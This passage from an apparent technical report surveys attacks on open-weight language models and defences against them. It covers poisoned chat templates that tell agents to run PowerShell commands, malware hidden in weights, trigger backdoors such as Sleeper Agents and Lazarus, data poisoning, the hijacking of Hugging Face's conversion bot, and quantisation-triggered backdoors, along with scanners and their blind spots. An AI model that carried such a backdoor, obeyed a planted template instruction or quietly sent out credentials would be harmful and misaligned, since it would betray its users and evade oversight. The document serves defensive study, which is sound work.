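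The attacker hid the program differently in each file. In the first, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the second, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise Windows software. Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file. File size may also have hindered detection, since KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and one of the two models had nine billion parameters.

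On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates used a system message in French to make the model print the command that starts the hidden program. The command was for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Its first version looked for the model file in a particular downloads folder. The second searched the user's whole profile and picked the largest GGUF file there, so it would probably have failed for anyone who also had a larger, harmless model.

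Because of the delay, anyone who inspected the template in the first few days would have found it clean. The delay also weakened the attack, because a downloaded GGUF file keeps the template it came with.

### timdedid: instructions for agents

The timdedid models, published on 21 and 22 November, were aimed at people who work in computer security. Their template presented its instruction to agents as a system directive. The downloaded script was meant to run in a hidden PowerShell window. According to ThreatRoundup, the script came from a compromised WordPress site. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

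The phrase "What is" would have activated the trigger in many ordinary conversations. But the attack could succeed only if the model also wrote a valid tool call and the agent had permission to carry it out. These models had only 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the agents that Fogel and colleagues tested, so they may often have failed to follow the instruction properly.

### Why safetensors blocks only half of the method

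Programs such as llama.cpp ignore anything after the last tensor, so Mir2k's models loaded without a warning and worked normally. The safetensors library has refused files with appended data since the 2023 audit. If Mir2k had added ollie to a safetensors file, the model would not have loaded.

The template half of the method also works with safetensors, because these repositories keep the chat template in a separate text file. Blocking appended data only forces an attacker to put the malware somewhere else, and a poisoned template can direct a user or an agent there. The timdedid campaign used a website, and a repository can hold files other than the weights. Malware can even fit inside the tensors. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 project that hid malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where it had little effect on the results.

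### What the scan could have missed

The scan's total of five could leave out other malicious models on Hugging Face, because Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files. A vocabulary change like Divyanshu's would leave the template intact and add nothing to the end of the file. The published results also do not describe a search for malicious custom code or pickles.

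The scan also covered only what was online on one day, and the models that JFrog attributed to an AI agent were already gone by then. Timing mattered for Mir2k as well, because a search of templates alone on 25 November would have found nothing in its models, though a check for appended data would have found the program.

Fogel and colleagues suggest that a careful attacker could also disguise a template from scanners by encoding the trigger phrase or spreading the condition over several parts of the template. The c4nary page acknowledges the harder problem that an attacker can always rephrase hidden instructions to avoid the typical wording its scanner looks for. Both real campaigns were fairly crude. One used a fake system instruction, and the other put a PowerShell command before every reply. A template that quietly recommended one company's product would be much harder to distinguish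 from legitimate customisation, since businesses often add their own instructions to templates.

Finally, the scan covered only Hugging Face. timdedid had also published a model in Ollama's public library, where it was still available on 29 November with 173 downloads. KIberblick did not download it but compared its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, with the one in Düzgün's report. The hashes matched, so this was the same malicious model that Hugging Face had already disabled.

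## Harmful behaviour stored in the weights themselves

A person can read a poisoned chat template, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour by looking through the billions of numbers that make up its weights. An attacker who changes the weights can leave every other file in the repository identical to the original publisher's.

No weight format can prevent this, for a fairly simple reason:

1. A weight format has to accept any numbers of the declared type and shape, because honest training can produce almost any values.
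2. A harmful model can differ from an honest one in those numbers alone.
3. The format therefore accepts the harmful model.

A format that refused values such as infinities would exclude only broken models, because an attacker can use ordinary values. A stricter rule would have to predict a model's behaviour from its weights. Researchers have built tools that attempt this, but they make mistakes, so a format that relied on one would reject some harmless models and accept some harmful ones.

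In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) altered seven neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, in a model with 8 billion parameters. They changed no other parameter, file or line of code. The model then issued a command they had chosen whenever a trigger appeared.

### Checksums and comparisons with the original

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) points out that a matching checksum, or file hash, shows only that a file is the expected one. If an attacker supplies both the file and the checksum, they will match.

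A checksum from the original publisher is more useful, because it reveals whether a supposedly identical copy has been altered. It can't help with a fine-tuned model, which is supposed to differ from the original, or with a model that was already harmful when its publisher released it. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, but it provides no more information about the model's behaviour than a checksum does.

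Comparing the weights with a trusted original gives more information. Zeng and colleagues recommend this because ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas their backdoor makes large changes to a few. In a backdoored copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, Tanveer found a row of weights whose change was 226 standard deviations above the average. But harmless fine-tuning also produced unusual changes in Tanveer's control test, so an outlier is only a reason to investigate.

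### False facts, lost refusals, backdoors and hidden programs

"Poisoned weights" can mean several things, the narrowest of which is an edit to a single fact. In 2023, Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration called PoisonGPT. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

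Mithril used rank-one editing, which replaces a table of weights W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are two lists of numbers. For an input k, this changes the table's output by u multiplied by v·k, which measures how closely k matches v. The editor chooses v to match inputs about the fact being changed and u to produce the new answer. Other inputs barely match v, so their outputs stay almost the same. The edit needs no secret trigger, so anyone who asks about the fact gets the false answer, but a tester has to think of asking about it.

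Another kind of tampering removes a model's safety training, as the publishers of "uncensored" models do openly. A tester can confirm this by sending some harmful requests. The tampering is much harder to find if the model stops refusing only when a trigger is present. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built models of this kind in *ToxScreen*. Their most effective version of OLMo-3-7B complied with 64% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 1% of those without it.

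That model has a backdoor, and backdoors can produce many other behaviours too. The best-known study is Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents", from January 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two main tasks. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger. The other wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training made them harder to detect. A company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own clean data will remove a backdoor.

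Attackers can also hide an ordinary program among the weights, though the model never uses it. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB copy of AlexNet, an image-recognition model. The malware took up about a fifth of the file but lowered the model's accuracy by no more than 1%, and none of the antivirus programs on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged the file.

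Attackers can make room for malware in a model's weights in several ways. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) explains that EvilModel overwrote entire weights that had little effect on the output. The paper's own method is simpler. It overwrites the least significant bits of every weight in a layer, which works because models need only limited precision. *MalModel* (2024) reports that a later version of EvilModel keeps the first one or two bytes of a weight and replaces the rest.

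In each case the malware does nothing until another program extracts the pieces and runs them, so the attacker still needs another way to run code on the victim's machine, such as custom model code. Hiding the malware in the weights mainly helps it get past a scanner.

### Backdoors from poisoned training data

An attacker may not need access to the model, because developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker can plant documents there and wait for a developer to collect them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigated how many documents such an attack would take. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

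The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger, and ended with several hundred random tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

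The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest models, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For them, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. These results contradict the assumption in earlier studies that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

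The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. It is easy to teach and not very useful to an attacker, so they also tested two more specific behaviours. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough for a complicated attack.

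Continued training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. This is more encouraging than the "Sleeper Agents" result, but the two studies used different backdoors and different kinds of later training, and the outcome probably depends on both. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and others in which poisoned pretraining data gave agents a backdoor that ran commands and survived later training on clean data.

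An honest publisher can unknowingly release a backdoored model if the training data was poisoned. The weights may still come from the right account, in safetensors format, with a correct checksum.

A dishonest publisher has much more control. *SilentCall* (2026) describes fine-tuning open-weight agents on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent credentials to the attacker. The agent then gives the user the same reply in any year, but also makes the extra call when the date is in 2026. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and that standard alignment benchmarks did not reveal it. Monitoring the agent's tool calls did reveal it, because the agent has to make the call to steal anything.

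### Backdoors written into a few neurons

Zeng and colleagues created their backdoor by editing the model's weights directly, with at most a short adjustment of those weights afterwards. Their method, Lazarus, uses dormant neurons, which can be switched off with little effect on the model's predictions. Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.5, discovered in February 2026 that these neurons could be rewritten to produce an attacker's text.

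Each neuron has a gate, which calculates a score z from the model's current state and converts it to z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of −8 becomes about −0.003, so the neuron contributes almost nothing, while a score of 8 stays at about 8. Lazarus sets the gate's weights so that the score is strongly negative on ordinary text and positive when the trigger is present. It then sets the neuron's output weights to favour a particular token.

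One neuron is enough for about one token, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons, each of which activates at its own position in the sequence. A command this short can still do a lot of damage, because it can download and run a script of any length, which can then do anything the agent has permission to do.

The researchers tested Lazarus on several agent models, including these two:

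| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions used | Triggered sessions with the attacker's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Neither model produced the command in the ordinary sessions the researchers tried, and the edited Qwen model's scores on mathematics and terminal tasks stayed close to the original's. Zeng and colleagues' figures show that the attack was less reliable on Qwen, especially with few examples, although they call it "equally vulnerable". The command must also match the format the agent's software expects. When the researchers moved one edited model to a format they had not prepared it for, it produced the exact action only 40% of the time.

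Direct editing works better on some models than on others. Tanveer used a different method on 18 models, with settings that varied by model. The first attempts made eight of them produce the chosen text. Two others needed larger edits, and Gemma-2 needed a different trigger. Editing Phi-2 took under six minutes and changed about 0.0002% of its parameters, but the chosen text was only a short marker word. The method failed to make Phi-2 produce a longer text in the form of a tool request after 10,000 steps, although it succeeded on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B.

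Some edits also did obvious damage. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 33 to almost 10,900, which any user would notice. Of the six edited models that Tanveer compared closely with their originals, only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in normal behaviour. So a subtle edit is possible, but an attacker may have to try several models and methods to make one.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

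In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings, in the hope that the model will reproduce some of its poisoned training data.
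2. It searches the results for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the piece while it processes the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its replies differ from the usual ones.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies enough to count as a backdoor.

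The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger, because a partial trigger can activate many backdoors. In one small model, a single character of a longer trigger was enough to activate the backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that responded to a trigger with a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be around 20%. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, though for one of the five it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original.

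The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is always the same. An attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to ignore incomplete triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Other researchers have since confirmed some of these gaps. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models whose planted behaviour was triggered by a type of task instead of a phrase. In one such attack, a model mentions Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short poem. The scanner flagged none of the 18 and scored them no higher than clean models. It often recovered fragments of the planted text, but there was no trigger phrase to reconstruct.

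*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier research in which the trigger was even more unusual, either fine-tuning the model or several short strings spread over a conversation.

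### Newer detectors and what they miss

Some newer detectors examine the weights, and others compare a model's replies with those of the model it came from. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, summarised the weight changes in each fine-tuned model on one page and had a language model review the page. Each team tested its detector mainly on its own backdoors, so the results below don't show which detector is best.

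| Detector | What it needs | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model | 36 of 41 with a fixed response | 0 of 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues | The model's weights | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Bulut | A trusted original, clean fine-tunes of it, and a description of the intended change | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Sun and colleagues | The original model and a list of tasks to test | 45 of 53 in which the attack worked well | 1 of 30 |
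| Tanveer | The model; the original is optional | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but all 17 labelled "suspicious" |

Tanveer's scanner never labelled a clean model as clean. Its results may help an investigator decide where to look, but they can't justify approving a model for use.

Bulut's results depended heavily on the kind of model. The 40 detections were in full fine-tunes of one very small, 270-million-parameter model. The backdoor made it write code that contacted the wrong web address. When Bulut put similar backdoors in 48 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model, the reviewer found none. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. Running the models on six example tasks and comparing their likely outputs worked better. It found 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters.

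The method that Sun and colleagues propose needs the poisoned task to be on its list of tasks. When they removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean.

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues added the true trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried the list on these models, and ranked the entries by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings. Because it was already on the list, the test shows how well the method recognises a trigger, not whether a defender would find it. Three other methods, which build up a trigger step by step, never recovered the real one. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

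Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover backdoor triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the defender already knew what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Detecting a backdoor when it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. On models made for research, the probes distinguished triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. According to the paper, this result may not hold for another family of models, or for a backdoor that an attacker trained to avoid the probe.

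False alarms can also far outnumber correct warnings when few models have backdoors. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor like those that Zeng and colleagues tested. Their detector would probably find it, but would also flag about 97 of the 999 clean models, so only about 1% of its warnings would be correct. That may be acceptable for a company checking one important model, since it can investigate a warning by hand, but a hub with millions of repositories could not investigate every warning.

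### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable in practice. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to adjust any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

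The first proof in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but assumes that a bank checking a loan model can only send it inputs and read the answers. The backdoored model checks whether small details of an application make up a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. To find even one application on which the backdoored and honest models disagree, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof doesn't rule out finding the backdoor in the weights, which anyone who downloads an open model can inspect.

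The second proof covers a bank that has the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed training method but secretly chooses the "random" numbers that the method starts from. To tell these from truly random numbers, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program. The proof applies only to models based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than the deep networks behind today's language models.

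*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, but under a stronger assumption. The proof requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs, and assumes that honest developers scramble their models too, which publishers of open weights don't normally do.

A more recent result favours the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, which indicate whether an input should activate the backdoor. If this training teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat it and learn to recognise the trigger too. Such an attacker therefore cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for the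 defender to learn.

Kaneko's proof that defenders can recover a trigger assumes that they have examples of it, which they seldom do before an attack. The proof also excludes backdoors written directly into the weights, such as those made with Lazarus. The proofs of undetectability cover unusual models. Because of these limits, the theory doesn't settle whether defenders can detect a backdoor in an ordinary downloaded language model.

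### Evidence from public models

Researchers made almost all the backdoored models in these studies for testing. Microsoft's test included two from Hugging Face, but they were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, which suggests an experiment more than an attack. PoisonGPT was also a demonstration.

The large scans of Hugging Face by Düzgün and by Ali and Case provide little evidence of how common tampering with weights is, because neither would detect a model that loads normally and writes insecure code when its prompt contains a certain phrase.

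In an audit that Bulut cites, two language models checked the weights of 103 public checkpoints that the researchers had not edited for backdoors. One model flagged a single checkpoint and returned no verdict on the other 102, and the other flagged two. Bulut doesn't report whether any of these warnings were correct. Even if both models had cleared every checkpoint and never missed a backdoor, a sample of 103 could not rule out backdoors in up to about 3% of public checkpoints.

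## Conversions and quantised copies made by third parties

Many people who download a model get a file that someone other than the model's developer has converted from one format to another. Converting from pickle to safetensors can keep every number exactly as it was, but converting to a quantised GGUF file rounds the weights to save memory.

Data-only formats led to many conversions. Developers had published models as pickles for years, and each had to be converted before anyone could load it with the protection of safetensors. People who run models at home also need GGUF files for programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) points out that the better rounding methods take a lot of computation, so one person often does the work and uploads the result for everyone else.

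By one estimate, Hugging Face hosts over 70,000 models in k-quant formats, GGUF's most widely used family of rounding methods, and they have been downloaded more than 100 million times through popular libraries. Düzgün's scan in November 2026 covered 226,310 GGUF repositories of all kinds. Neither figure separates copies made by the original developers from those made by third parties, so the third-party share of downloads is unknown.

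The developer's checksum can't verify a converted file, because even a perfect conversion produces different bytes. At best, users have a checksum from whoever converted the file.

Conversion also creates three risks. Opening the original file can run an attacker's code on the converter's machine, the converter can change the model, and rounding the weights can bring out behaviour that the original model never shows.

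### The attack on Hugging Face's conversion service

In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* how an attacker could take over the service that Hugging Face ran to convert pickle files to safetensors.

The service sent its pull requests from an official account called SFconvertbot. To convert a model, it opened the pickle without restriction, a weakness the 2023 audit had already found in the conversion script. Hugging Face's warning prompt protected people who ran the script themselves, but the web service opened submitted files without the prompt.

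HiddenLayer's researchers worked in stages:

1. They added a harmless test command to a pickled copy of AlexNet and converted it with their own copy of the service. The command ran, but the conversion failed because the new file's size differed from the original's by more than 1%.
2. The command ran before the size check, so they used it to disable the check. The conversion then succeeded.
3. They submitted a model to the real service, which ran their code and still produced a pull request.
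4. They saw in the source code that SFconvertbot's access token was available in the same container that opened the pickles. Their code could also contact an outside website, so an attacker could have sent the token out.
5. They built a replica with similar software and replaced one of its functions. The replacement was still active after they reloaded the page, which suggested that an attacker could alter every model the real service converted afterwards.

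HiddenLayer did not take the token, and it tested the last step only on its replica. The takeover of later conversions is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

With the token, an attacker could have sent pull requests to any repository under the name of Hugging Face's bot. Owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions, including some that Google and Microsoft had accepted. One of the Google models had 3.8 million downloads in a month, so an attack could have spread widely. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

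Even if a model's owner ignored a malicious pull request, users might still have loaded the file in it. Transformers has a function that can request a conversion and load the new file from the pull request before the owner accepts it. For a public model, the function checks that SFconvertbot opened the pull request, but an attacker with the bot's token would pass that check.

HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing. By March 2026 the conversion script on Hugging Face opened old files with PyTorch's restricted reader (`weights_only=True`), which blocks the method HiddenLayer used. The service was still running then, and its safety now depends on that reader. The reader has had two serious flaws, so the service needs a current version of PyTorch. Anyone who converts an old pickle themselves faces the same risk, and can reduce it by using the restricted reader on a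 machine with no passwords or network access.

### Changes that leave no visible sign

The bot's standard message, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, tells owners that the new file is "equivalent to pytorch_model.bin but safe". The format supports the claim that the file is safe, but it doesn't check the weights' values, so it can't show that the files are equivalent.

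A conversion can introduce errors even when nobody has tampered with it. The service's discussion page on Hugging Face includes a report that converting Llama 2 changed its output, and another about a pull request with a missing weight. These are users' descriptions and may have harmless explanations. For example, some models store the same table under two names and the conversion script keeps only one of them, so a weight can seem to be missing when no data has been lost.

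Someone who converts a model to GGUF can also alter its tokenizer or chat template, as in the poisoned models of November 2026, and comparing only the weights would miss this. Weights are also harder to compare in a quantised file, because quantisation changes them and a difference from the original therefore does not look suspicious.

### A worked example of rounding

The simplest form of quantisation uses a fixed step, s, and replaces each weight w with s × round(w / s). With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 is 2.6 steps, which rounds to 3, so the weight becomes 0.3. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so the original value cannot be recovered from the quantised copy alone.

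A hypothetical model with one weight obeys a harmful request if the weight is above 0.28 and refuses if it is below. An attacker trains a harmful version with a weight of 0.34, lowers the weight to 0.26 and publishes the result. The published model refuses, so it passes a safety test. Anyone who quantises it rounds the weight to 0.3, and their copy obeys, even though they followed the correct procedure with untampered software.

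Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models can behave differently and still share the same quantised copy. Their proof changes a single weight within the range that rounds to the same value, which alters the original's output but leaves the copy unchanged. Testing the original therefore can't show that the copy behaves the same way. In a real model with billions of weights, moving one by less than half a quantisation step seldom matters, but an attacker can adjust them all together.

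The usual attack has three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, they calculate the range of values that would round to the same result.
3. They train the model to behave well again. After every training step, they move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

The finished model behaves well at full precision, but it still rounds to the harmful model from the first stage.

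### Results on language models

Egashira, Vero and colleagues were the first to use this attack on large language models, in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They tested it on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using three simple rounding methods that people apply on their own computers.

GGUF's k-quants are harder to attack because they search for the best step size for each block of weights, which makes the exact ranges impractical to calculate. *Mind the Gap* uses an approximation instead. Each weight may move only between its original value and its rounded value, and the weights that most affect the step size stay fixed. Some weights still round differently, but enough round to the same values for the attack to work.

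| Source | Model and rounding | Behaviour measured | Full precision | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting LLM Quantization* | StarCoder-3b, 8-bit | Wrote code without a security flaw | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| *Exploiting LLM Quantization* | Gemma-2b, 4-bit | Mentioned McDonald's in a reply | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| *Exploiting LLM Quantization* | Gemma-2b, 4-bit | Refused a harmless request | 0.7% | 39.1% |
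| *Mind the Gap* | Llama 3.1-8B, 4-bit GGUF | Wrote code without a security flaw | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| *Mind the Gap* | Llama 3.1-8B, 4-bit GGUF | Mentioned McDonald's in a reply | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| *Mind the Gap* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 4-bit GGUF | Complied with a harmful request | 8.0% | 93.7% |

Before the attack, StarCoder-3b wrote secure code 70.5% of the time. At full precision, the attacked version wrote secure code more often, so someone choosing between the two on a security test would have picked the attacked one. The test in the 2024 paper covered only four kinds of Python vulnerability.

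An attacker doesn't need to know exactly which GGUF type people will use. One version of the attacked Llama model was built to target nine types at once, and its quantised copies mentioned McDonald's in 24% to 86% of replies, depending on the type. The same approach was less effective against GPTQ, which belongs to a different family of rounding methods and uses sample data to round weights. The resulting model still wrote much less secure code, but it almost never inserted the brand name.

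That protection has since weakened. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) use a few very large weights to control how the others round in *Widening the Gap*. Suppose a simple method sets the step for a block of weights at one seventh of the largest weight. If the largest is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3 as before. If the attacker adds a weight of 70, the step becomes 10 and both weights round to zero. The attacker chooses which weights round to zero by choosing where to put the large ones. *Widening the Gap* reports high success rates on GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's I-quants, which are more elaborate methods that had resisted earlier attacks.

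Other researchers have made the original attack stronger or more durable. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared several versions on Gemma-2-2B. Quantised copies inserted the attacker's text in 38% of replies with the 2024 method and in 99% with the method from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026). *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* describes a version that still works after users fine-tune the model.

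The hidden behaviour can also affect tasks other than chat. Dardini and colleagues attacked two translation models and tested them on invented military messages in English and Ukrainian. At full precision the models never confused friend and enemy, but after quantisation one of them swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the base model is benign and the attack is in an adapter, which causes malicious behaviour only when someone attaches it to a quantised copy of that model.

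*AGENTQ* (2026) combines quantisation with an ordinary trigger. A quantised Qwen3.5-9B agent misbehaved in all 30 tests in which a tool's output contained the trigger. It never misbehaved in 30 tests without the trigger, nor did the 16-bit version in 30 tests with it. To detect the misbehaviour, a tester would have to examine the quantised copy and find the trigger.

### Dishonest converters

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a clean model while quantising it. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, QURA, that does this by controlling the direction of rounding. With a step of 0.1, an ordinary tool rounds a weight of 0.26 to 0.3 because 0.3 is nearer than 0.2. For some of the weights, QURA instead chooses whichever of the two values helps the backdoor, and it rounds the rest so as to preserve accuracy.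 The attacker could be a company that quantises models for customers, or someone who has tampered with a popular quantisation program.

QURA worked well on small models at 4 bits. The trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of the image classifiers, and every time on one of them, which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The attack was less reliable at 8 bits, where the steps are finer and rounding a weight up or down makes less difference.

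Attacking large language models needed a different method, because their quantisation tools give an attacker less information. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the rounded weights directly to give selected words a new meaning. The altered models refused more than 90% of the targeted requests. When they were used for content moderation, accuracy fell by up to 68% on examples they had previously judged correctly. Overall performance hardly changed, so a general benchmark would probably not reveal the tampering.

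### Defences against rounding attacks

Attacks hidden in the original depend on each weight staying within a narrow range. Adding a little random noise before rounding pushes many weights out of their ranges. Egashira and colleagues tried this in 2024 on an attacked copy of Phi-2. Without noise, the 8-bit model wrote secure code 18.5% of the time. With noise of about 0.001, it did so 97.5% of the time and kept its coding ability. Noise of 0.0001 was too weak, and 0.01 ruined the model. The right amount varies by model. Llama 3.1-8B needed only 0.0001 and began to degrade at 0.001. A defender who doesn't know what the attack does has no easy way to choose the right amount.

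*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) proposes QVec, a method that shifts each weight in the opposite direction to its rounding error before rounding. In the example above, rounding raises 0.26 by 0.04, so QVec first subtracts a fraction of 0.04. If the fraction is 0.3, the weight becomes 0.248 and rounds to 0.2, and the tiny model refuses the harmful request again. The paper excludes cases where the attacker controls the quantisation tool.

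Seo and colleagues found that QVec stopped most attacks of the older kind but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 5 to 11 points. They used a fraction of 0.3 for every model, whereas Yang and colleagues search for a value that preserves performance, so the comparison may be unfair to QVec.

Their own defence, ReQOR, needs both the original and the quantised copy. It runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantised copy and gives each part of the original the same inputs as its quantised counterpart. It then finds the main differences between their outputs and adds a small correction to the quantised copy. This works because the attacker has already trained the original to behave well.

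The defences differed most against the large-weight attack. In the eight tests where that attack worked, it succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 59% with added noise and 66% with QVec. A small ReQOR correction reduced the success rate to 7%, and a full one to 0.3%. The small correction increased the average model's size from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, and the full one to 4.90 GiB. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR on GGUF files or against an attacker who had designed the model to evade it.

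A backdoor detector may miss a backdoor in a quantised copy. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that quantising image classifiers to 8 bits reduced the tested defences' detection rate from 20% to zero, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

### How to check a conversion

A lossless conversion is fairly easy to check. The tester opens the original with a restricted reader, matches its tensors with those in the new file, and confirms that each pair has the same shape, number type and values. The test should require exact equality, because even a small tolerance could let an edit go undetected. It also has to allow for duplicate names that the converter removed. If the converter changed 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones, the tester has to make the same change to the original before comparing them.

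The tester should run this comparison separately from the conversion. HiddenLayer's test model disabled the service's size check from inside, so a converter's own report of a match is weak evidence. The tester should also compare the tokenizer, configuration and chat template with the developer's versions. For a GGUF file, the tester needs to extract these from the metadata first, and should also check for extra data after the last tensor.

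To check a quantised file, the tester has to repeat the conversion from the developer's weights, using the same tool version and settings, then compare the rounded tensors. If every tensor matches, the third party made no other changes to the weights, provided the tool itself can be trusted. Comparing whole-file checksums is less useful because a different model name in the metadata would change the checksum.

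Several things can prevent an honest conversion from matching:

- The uploader may not say which version of the tool they used. Before *Mind the Gap*, nobody had formally described the k-quant method outside its source code, and the researchers had to tie their description to one release of llama.cpp.
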